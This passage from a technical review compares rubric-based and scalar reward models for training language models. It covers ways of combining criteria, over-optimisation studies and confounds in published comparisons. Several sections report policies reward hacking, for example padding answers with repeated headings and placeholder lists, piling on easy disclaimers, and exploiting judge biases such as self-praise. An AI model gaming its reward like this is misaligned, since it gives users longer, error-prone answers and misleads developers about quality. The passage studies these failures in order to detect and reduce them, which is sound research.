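The weighted sum improved writing, but the researchers have not established why. In conversation, grouping the original criteria and using a whole-rubric score each recovered most of the loss. In science, grouping the original criteria gained only 2.6 points over the sum, and the whole-rubric score gained 0.5 to 3.2, depending on the run. ProRubric gained 7.5, so rewriting the criteria seems to have mattered there.

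It's less clear that the science answers got worse. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers without a rubric, it preferred the weighted-sum policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 pairs, because it gave completeness more weight than brevity. GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. They disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

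ProRubric had the best average on seven ordinary benchmarks at both model sizes, but it beat the weighted sum by only 1.3 and 1.8 points, so the case against the sum is much stronger in medicine than on general tasks.

### Joint conditions on separate verdicts

A formula can also impose joint conditions after the judge has scored each criterion separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is the usual weighted sum. This prevents optional criteria from making up for an essential failure, but it can produce ties. Both answers in the sodium bicarbonate example fail an essential criterion, so both would score 0 and GRPO would not favour the safer one.

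Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule for criteria that depend on one another. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, represents these dependencies as a graph with links from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. It then adjusts the judge's score for each criterion:

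qᵢ = pᵢ × ∏ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for criterion i, and the product covers the conditions that criterion i depends on. The adjusted score for condition j is qⱼ, and λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that criterion i keeps if condition j fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

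Suppose a judge scores an answer about a baby's fever 0.9 for giving advice suited to the baby's age, but only 0.3 for establishing that age, which is a strong prerequisite for the advice. The multiplier is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, so the score for the advice falls from 0.9 to about 0.40. An ordinary sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard condition would count none of it.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, changing only the combination rule. The scores below are averages over three runs and three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law.

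| Combination rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard conditions, same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard conditions did worse than the sum, whereas grouping did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This is possibly because a hard rule applied to separate verdicts lets one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancel every criterion that depends on it, while a judge that reads the whole group can weigh the criteria together. The studies also measured different things, since Lv and colleagues scored policies with benchmark rubrics and did not use held-out criteria to look for hidden damage.

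Clearer wording accounts for more than half of GEAR's gain. Writing the same conditions into the text of each criterion and using an ordinary sum raised the average over both policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The links also matter, because a graph with randomly rearranged links scored slightly below the plain sum on HealthBench.

People compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. This is good evidence that a better formula can improve a factored reward. But the study didn't train a policy on a whole-rubric score, where the judge can account for the same dependencies without a graph.

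### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even without dependencies, two criteria with equal weights can affect the total by very different amounts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* studies judges that score each criterion as log P(yes) − log P(no). It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If a judge usually judges two criteria correctly, but its P(yes) is near 0 or 1 for the first and closer to 0.5 for the second, the first has a larger gain.

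With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3 on a dataset with known correct verdicts. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above average therefore moves the total about 2.5 times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below.

Correcting this imbalance made the rankings worse. When the researchers used the correct verdicts to rescale every criterion to the same gain, the share of response sets that the judge ranked entirely correctly, by number of criteria met, fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain also enlarges the random error in that criterion's score.

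An imbalance can also help if the better response meets the criteria with larger gains. The original scores ranked 99.0% of such pairs correctly, compared with 86.4% when the imbalance favoured the worse response. The researchers therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. Their method gave the best WritingBench result among the rules they compared.

Turning the scores into yes/no verdicts did far more harm than the imbalance. With yes/no verdicts, only 31.4% of the sets were ranked entirely correctly, partly because the totals often tie. A developer who sums verdicts may therefore gain more from keeping the judge's confidence in each verdict than from looking for perfect weights.

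### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Examiners face a similar problem when they compare students who answered different questions correctly. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates a student's ability from the full pattern of answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* applies it to rubrics in a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT).

RRT assumes that every response has one underlying quality, z, and that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion. The probability that response i meets criterion j is

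P(met) = Φ(aⱼ(zᵢ − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's text, and training keeps updating it. The reward is the most likely value of z given all the verdicts and a bell-shaped starting assumption centred on 0.

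The study uses a three-criterion example to prove that RRT can reverse the ranking given by counting the criteria met. Answer A meets two criteria of difficulty 0 and fails the third, while answer B meets only the third. The table shows the rewards the formula gives as the third criterion becomes harder, with every discrimination set to 1 and a prior with a standard deviation of 1.

| Difficulty of the third criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
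|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.05 |

An equally weighted sum would always give A two thirds of the points and B one third. RRT ranks B above A only when the third criterion is extremely hard. At a difficulty of 4, only about one response in 30,000 would be good enough to have an even chance of meeting it. In less extreme cases, RRT mainly changes the spacing between rewards and breaks ties. At a difficulty of 2, an answer that meets only the hard criterion earns 0.24 and one that meets only a single easy criterion earns −0.02, while a sum would give both the same score.

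The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts with rubrics. On average, the untrained policy met 71.0% of criteria, the weighted-sum policy 73.4% and the RRT policy 75.1%. RRT therefore beat the weighted sum by 1.7 points with this model, but it was 0.2 points behind with Qwen3.5-2B and only 0.1 points ahead with Llama 3.1 8B.

Each result comes from a single training run, so a gain of 1.7 points is weak evidence. The evaluation also counts criteria from the same kind of rubric used in training. On HealthBench and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the gains were 0.1 to 0.7 points.

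RRT's assumption of a single underlying quality is also doubtful for some rubrics, because meeting one criterion can make meeting another less likely. For example, an answer that covers every possible cause of a fever may be less clear about what to do. The researchers suggest using several underlying qualities for such rubrics.

The method may be more useful for saving money. It can predict which criteria will reveal most about the current responses, so the judge needs to score only those. A policy trained with half the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained on a weighted sum of all of them.

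### Weights learned from comparisons

The remaining option is to keep the weighted sum but learn the weights from comparisons between responses. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) is an early example, which used written rules to rank the responses. For a request that the model should refuse, a short apology and refusal earned the top rank of 7. Each fault, such as judgmental language, lowered the rank by one point, and a refusal containing disallowed content ranked lowest, at 1.

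The researchers fitted the weights of their true-or-false propositions to reproduce these rankings. They then added the resulting score to that of a scalar reward model trained only for helpfulness, so the total reward combined a general preference score with named safety criteria.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, use a much broader set of criteria. They started from the published constitution for Claude, Anthropic's language model, which describes how it should behave, and used a language model to turn it into 329 criteria. Their experiments used the 89 that varied enough between responses or that they wanted to adjust. A judge scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is

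r(x, y) = Σ βⱼφⱼ(x, y)

where φⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ is its learned weight. To fit the weights, the researchers gave a language model the full constitution and had it rank several responses to each prompt. They used a Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. The probability that a response comes first is

P(y₁ first) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / Σ exp(r(x, yₘ))

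where the sum covers all the responses. The model then removes the winner and applies the same formula to the rest. With only two responses, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. A Bradley-Terry reward and a rubric reward can therefore be the same statistical model with different inputs. A scalar reward model weights internal values that also change during training, while the rubric version weights named scores from a judge and learns only the weights. *Auto-Rubric* makes a similar point, treating network weights and written rubrics as two ways to specify a preference model.

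A rubric model with 89 weights to learn instead of billions can work with few comparisons, but it can't learn about a quality that its criteria miss. Its score is still a weighted sum, so strengths on other criteria can make up for a serious fault unless the weight on that fault is large enough.

Suppose the fitted weights were 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to want. One answer scores 1 point higher than another on accuracy but 2 points lower on sycophancy. The more accurate answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2, so the model predicts that it wins 55% of the time. If a developer changes the sycophancy weight to −0.3, the lead rises to 1.4 and the probability to 80%.

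Gaebler and colleagues found a real case like this. The weights fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution that guided those rankings discourages it. The researchers subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and trained new policies, whose ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to written arguments.

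A second experiment compared the rubric model with ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, including three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. The researchers altered preferences about job recommendations to increasingly match gender stereotypes. Policies trained with the ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the rubric rewards changed little. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender an answer favoured, so the model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

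However, the two kinds of model had different training data. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job preferences, all subject to the alteration. The rubric model trained on 200 of those, plus about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks. Some of its resistance to bias may have come from that extra data.

These experiments show that a developer can inspect and adjust learned weights, but they don't show that the rubric model produces better policies overall. For two of the three base models, its rankings on prompts that set helpfulness against harm agreed with those of established reward models about as well as the established models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on the other tasks. The policies learned by imitating the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, so the experiments didn't test the fitted weights on new responses from a policy learning to exploit them.

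## What happens when a policy is trained hard against each reward

If trained for long enough, a policy usually finds ways to raise its reward without giving better answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. They first measured it with scalar reward models, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that it also happens with rubric rewards. The two kinds of reward tend to fail in different ways, but there seems to be no published experiment showing which fails first.

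### How true quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation is hard to study because human judgements of quality are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true quality of a response. This gold model picked the better response in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

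The gold score rose at first, then fell while the small model's score kept rising. In reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the curve

gold score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. The constant a describes how quickly training helps at first, and b describes how quickly the benefit runs out.

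The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8, when the KL divergence is about 20. If b is 0.3 instead, it peaks at 3.1, when the divergence is about 106. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train against them for longer and improve more.

A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the peak. A larger policy gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount.

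Gao and colleagues discuss several possible causes of the reversal. One is random error in the reward, which leads training to favour responses that scored well partly by luck. Under their assumptions, this slows the improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute most of the reversal to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a policy rewarded for length will keep lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

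Later researchers tried to delay the fall, for example by combining several reward models, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Others studied how much more preference data would help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement they could get grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In its simplest form, this rule means that 300,000 comparisons allow only about 25% more improvement than 3,000.

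Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so their rule may not hold for GRPO.

### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

A reward can make many mistakes without doing much harm if they concern only poor answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this for training that maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. The ideal result of such training gives each response a probability proportional to

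(original probability) × e^(reward / β)

With β at 0.1, training raises the probability of a response with a reward of 0.9, relative to one with a reward of 0.4, by a factor of 148. The trained policy therefore depends almost entirely on which responses get the highest rewards.

Their theorem makes two assumptions. For each prompt, a response's true quality is its percentile among the original policy's responses, from 0 to 1. The reward depends only on true quality and has the same spread of values, so it can put responses in the wrong order but cannot bunch them together. All such rewards then lead to the same KL divergence, and the trained policy's win rate against the original is

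∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u. The table gives the win rates from this formula for a correct reward and for two faulty ones. One faulty reward reverses the order of the worse half of responses, and the other reverses the order of the better half.

| β | KL divergence | Correct reward | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
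|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Under light training (the top row), the three rewards perform almost equally well. Under heavier training, errors in the worse half stop mattering, while errors in the better half make the win rate rise and then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

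The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get the same score. This leaves out an important kind of error, because real rewards can score one answer higher for being longer or sounding more confident.

The theorem also applies to any reward that fits its assumptions, whether a network or a rubric produced it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem in their survey to explain "why scalar rewards fail". *CDRRM* similarly describes the usual training of scalar reward models as inherently prone to reward hacking, but the theorem doesn't support that contrast between scalar and rubric rewards either.

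Rubrics can also fail to separate the best answers, because strong answers often meet the same criteria and tie. In an example from *Chasing the Tail*, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. After a language model revised the rubric, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27, partly because only one had called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

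### Refined rubrics and scalar models with the same judge

Zhang and colleagues tested whether revising rubrics in this way improves training. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and revised the rubric to distinguish between them. In the fullest version, it did this four times, choosing each pair from the top-scoring answers of 16 leading models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using a weighted sum of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts as the reward.

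An appendix adds Bradley-Terry reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of responses, one pair for each of about 5,000 prompts. The pairs came from the original policy, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or both. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each trained policy's medical answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

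| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 10.8% | 17.2% |
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric revised once, weaker answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Rubric revised once, stronger answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric revised four times, one strong model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubric revised four times, 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Scalar, policy's own responses | 26.8% | 30.4% |
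| Scalar, stronger model's responses | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Scalar, both | 30.7% | 30.3% |

The initial rubric had a lower win rate than all three scalar models. After one revision it still trailed the best of them, but after four it had caught up. On HealthBench, every rubric revised with stronger answers beat every scalar model. Which kind of reward won therefore depended on the quality of the rubric.

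Training a scalar model only on the stronger model's responses made the policy worse. Training it on both those responses and the policy's own raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scalar model learned superficial features of the stronger model's responses, which GPT-4.1 preferred but which did not make the policy more capable.

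These scalar models are weak by current standards. They learned from at most about 10,000 pairs, compared with 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can learn from other models' answers when they have far more data. The experiment is good evidence that rubrics can make better use of a few thousand examples, which matters in specialised fields where data are scarce, but it doesn't show that rubrics beat a strong scalar reward.

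GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences and judged the results. The researchers chose this setup, following Gao and colleagues' design, so that disagreements between the rubric writer and the final judge could not hide the effect of using better example answers. But a policy may then win by learning GPT-4.1's particular preferences. HealthBench is a partial check because physicians wrote its criteria.

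The refined rubrics also ranked strong answers better, though still not well. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's judgment 40.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The best refined rubrics, which came from a single strong model's answers, agreed 49.2% of the time. Rubrics from 16 models' answers agreed slightly less often, at 47.9%, but produced a better policy, so agreement on these pairs doesn't fully explain the gains.

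In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubric, or on a rubric with only one revision, peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark scores. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics declined only much later. Better rubrics delay over-optimisation but do not prevent it. The paper does not report comparable training curves for the scalar models.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

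A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks criteria as met when the response doesn't meet them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how often this happens during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which wasn't used in training, checked the verdicts.

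Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects six of them, the share is 60%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
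| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the policy's newly credited improvements. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same increase, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

HealthBench scores confirmed the decline with the weak judge. They rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and was still 31.6% at the end.

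The difference between the judges was larger in training than tests on fixed responses would suggest. On the untrained policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. Over the training runs, it wrongly passed about seven times as many, though the researchers counted these errors by a stricter rule. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore an incomplete guide to how reliable it will be during training, much as benchmark accuracy is for a scalar reward model.

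Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. They found three main kinds of error, each responsible for roughly a third of the cases:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the response meets only some of them. For example, it might ask for a feverish baby's age but not the baby's temperature.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits something that the response only implies, such as a reason for going to hospital that it never gives.
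- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response covers a related point but not the exact one required, for example by discussing fever medicine without giving the correct dose.

The proportions were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Splitting criteria into single requirements might prevent many errors of the first kind, although it also gives the policy more easy points to collect. Scoring each criterion in a separate call probably wouldn't help much, since it changed the judges' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

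Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with a different policy and a different gold judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on the harder part of HealthBench. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On scientific questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the science policy filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

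They reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to the same prompt were scored on the same reduced list, so GRPO could still compare them fairly. A formulaic trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out. Leaving out half of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, but barely changed the peak scores. Each figure comes from one training run, but at least one of the two dropout rates helped for every combination of subject and policy size, across two subjects and three sizes.

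Giving a judge better criteria may not be enough if it doesn't reason before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that do with judges that don't. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned increasingly high rewards while their scores from a separate gold judge fell. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge still did not produce strong policies. Training with reasoning judges did, at least by the gold judge's scores.

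Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge, using only the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely those responses would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's reward kept rising and so gave no signal to stop.

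### When the rubric leaves out a fault

Using a stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

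They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly listing things to include. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

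As expected, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria it met on errors and prohibitions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and these are among the easiest things to add to any answer. The average answer nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

In the comparison without a rubric, the judges were still given the five qualities in the table and told to score an answer that lists many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. This training tends to produce long, error-prone lists, so the instructions may have enlarged the reversal.

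The drop in factual correctness may have come mainly from longer answers rather than a loss of knowledge. The rating scale counted false claims, so a longer answer could score lower even if the same share of its claims were wrong. As policies met more inclusion criteria, their answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed almost no relationship to the number of criteria met. The additional false claims are still bad for a patient.

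The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. In 718 conversations without a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy 68% of the time when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy 57% of the time when it did not. The trained policy's HealthBench score had risen by about 10 percentage points. A score that adds up separate criteria can therefore rise a lot even when judges who compare whole answers see a slight decline.

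The study trained only one policy for each combination of subject and judge, so it can't show how much results vary between runs. Its evidence about inclusion criteria is also correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain a policy with more weight on faults. Adding up separate verdicts may also contribute, since the weighted sum did more harm than a whole-rubric score in the earlier medical comparison. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

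### How the failures differ

A scalar reward model tends to reward whatever accompanied the preferred responses in its training data, while a factored rubric reward tends to reward the items on its list and leave faults that aren't on it unpenalized.

| | Scalar reward model | Factored rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy exploits | Features that went with preferred responses, such as length or a confident tone | Items that are easy to add, and criteria that the judge passes too readily |
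| What the reward misses | Cases where those features no longer mean better answers | Faults that no criterion covers |
| How developers can respond | Collect new comparisons, or use a larger model or several models | Use a stronger judge, add criteria for faults, or vary the criteria during training |

Each reward can catch some errors that the other misses. If annotators dislike padded answers, a scalar model can learn to penalise padding even though nobody wrote a rule against it. A rubric can require a correct drug dose even if annotators usually overlooked dosing errors.

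Rubric failures are also easier to diagnose, because a developer can check the response against the criteria it was credited with meeting, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. With a scalar model, a developer has to design a separate test for each suspected bias.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a rubric judge is a language model with its own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. The reward was the judge's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings.

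The policy exploited a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in successful responses. On an instruction-following dataset, certain words were slightly more common in successful responses early in training, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful responses, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 478. The three runs that failed on HealthBench followed the same pattern. Rubric training can therefore amplify correlated features, as training on a scalar model does, if the judge is biased towards them. Because the researchers added the biases, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges have biases this strong.

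Gao and colleagues saw policies trained on scalar rewards write very long answers when short ones would have been better, and rubric-trained policies do this too. Length itself may earn a scalar reward, while under a rubric it may only be a by-product of covering more criteria. A length penalty would address the first cause directly, but a rubric-trained policy could still fill the shorter answer with easy items.

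### Which reward fails first?

No published experiment appears to have trained one policy against a strong scalar reward model and another against a factored rubric reward until quality fell, while tracking both policies with the same gold standard. The appendix to *Chasing the Tail* comes closest, since GPT-4.1 provided the preferences and rubrics and also judged the policies. But it reports only one result for each scalar model, so it can't show when those policies would have started to get worse.

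Results from separate studies can't replace a direct comparison of the two rewards. In two studies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gold scores of rubric-trained policies peaked at around step 200 to 240, but how much a step changes the policy depends heavily on the training settings. Gao and colleagues measured training by KL divergence instead, and their reward models were far weaker than today's.

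Rewards of each kind also vary widely in how much training they withstand before they fail. Larger scalar models withstand more than small ones, and a scalar model trained on both preferences and attribute ratings outperformed a plain Bradley-Terry model under heavy optimisation. For rubric rewards, a stronger judge or a more refined rubric can delay the decline well beyond the point where a weaker version fails. A carefully built reward of either kind could therefore outlast a careless one of the other, and the claim that rubrics are inherently harder to exploit has not been tested against a strong scalar model.

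## Confounds in the published comparisons and the design of a fair test

Published comparisons between rubrics and other rewards usually change more than the reward. Some of these other changes can shift a policy's score by as much as the gains that papers attribute to rubrics. Several of the changes favour rubrics, and the rest can favour either side.

### The judge and what it knows

A rubric reward often uses a larger model than the reward it is compared with, and a better judge can raise scores whether or not the rubric helps. *Judging the Judges* trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges, using the same medical prompts and rubrics and a whole-rubric score from each judge. The trained policies scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on the English part of HealthBench, and the untrained policy scored 25.7%. The choice of judge therefore changed the result by up to 4.3 points,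 slightly more than the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst judge.

Judges differ partly in how strictly they apply a rubric. One training question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required a clear statement that they should not. GPT-4o-mini still gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response arguing that overriding the refusal could be justified. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the same response 1.96.

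The amount of judging also matters, because judges are inconsistent. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had three models grade the same 100 answers to legal and financial questions four times each.

| Judge | Answers whose total score changed | Average standard deviation of an answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 3.1 points |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60% | 5.4 points |

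This noise hardly affects a benchmark average, because a standard deviation of 5.4 points per answer falls to about 0.2 points when averaged over 550 questions. It matters more in training, where GRPO compares only a handful of responses to each prompt. A scalar reward model always gives the same response the same score, so grading noise puts rubric rewards at a disadvantage unless researchers average repeated verdicts.

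The RAR² method averages them and also drops criteria on which the judge is too inconsistent. The judge gives K verdicts on each criterion for every response. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, then the share of variation in the average verdict that comes from stable differences between responses is

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

At a correlation of 0.2, this share is 20% for one verdict and 56% for five. The method generally keeps a criterion only if the share has at least a 55% probability of being half or more.

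Policies trained this way scored 3.1 points higher on average than policies trained on an ordinary weighted sum, and 3.7 points higher with a larger policy, although the weighted sum also averaged five verdicts. Dropping a similar number of criteria at random made the policy worse, so the gain came from dropping the unreliable ones. The experiment shows that handling a judge's noise better can add about 3 points, but it doesn't test whether separate scoring helps, because both rewards score criteria separately.

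*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gave its rubric a much larger advantage in judging by using a bigger model and repeated sampling.

A rubric can also contain information that the competing reward lacks. When Gunjal and colleagues let the rubric's writer see a reference answer, the policy's HealthBench score was about 4 points higher. A scalar reward model normally isn't given a reference answer, so comparing it with this kind of rubric confounds the effect of the rubric with that of the reference. Researchers can avoid this by adding the reference answer to the scalar model's input during both training and use.

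### Evaluation that resembles the training reward

HealthBench has the same format as factored rubric rewards, so it may score policies trained on them too highly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum raised the ordinary HealthBench score by 5.5 points but lowered the score on the physicians' held-out criteria by 28.1. A paper that reported only the ordinary score would have shown an improvement.

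*Health-SCORE* (2026) develops a cheaper substitute for physicians' rubrics but evaluates its policies on the physicians' rubrics to avoid circular evaluation. This is a useful precaution, but the test, like the training reward, still favors answers that cover listed items. Comparing whole answers without a rubric removes that similarity too.

The evaluation judge can also favour a policy that learned to score well with that judge or a similar one. *Judging the Judges* evaluated its policies with GPT-4o-mini, then regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family. The table shows the HealthBench scores of policies trained with a single judge.

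| Training judge | Evaluated by GPT-4o-mini | Evaluated by GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |

The three policies whose judges were unrelated to GPT-4o-mini lost 1.3 points on average, so GLM-5.3-Flash seems to give slightly lower scores in general. The policies trained with the two GPT judges lost 1.8 and 3.8 points more than that. These differences are a rough estimate of how much the overlap raised their scores, since the table has only one policy per judge.

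The paper concludes that the rankings stayed similar, and its own method, which combines two judges, came first under both evaluators. But the order changed among policies with closer scores. The policy trained with GPT-4o led the one trained with Qwen3-235B by 2.6 points under GPT-4o-mini and trailed it by 0.5 under GLM-5.3-Flash.

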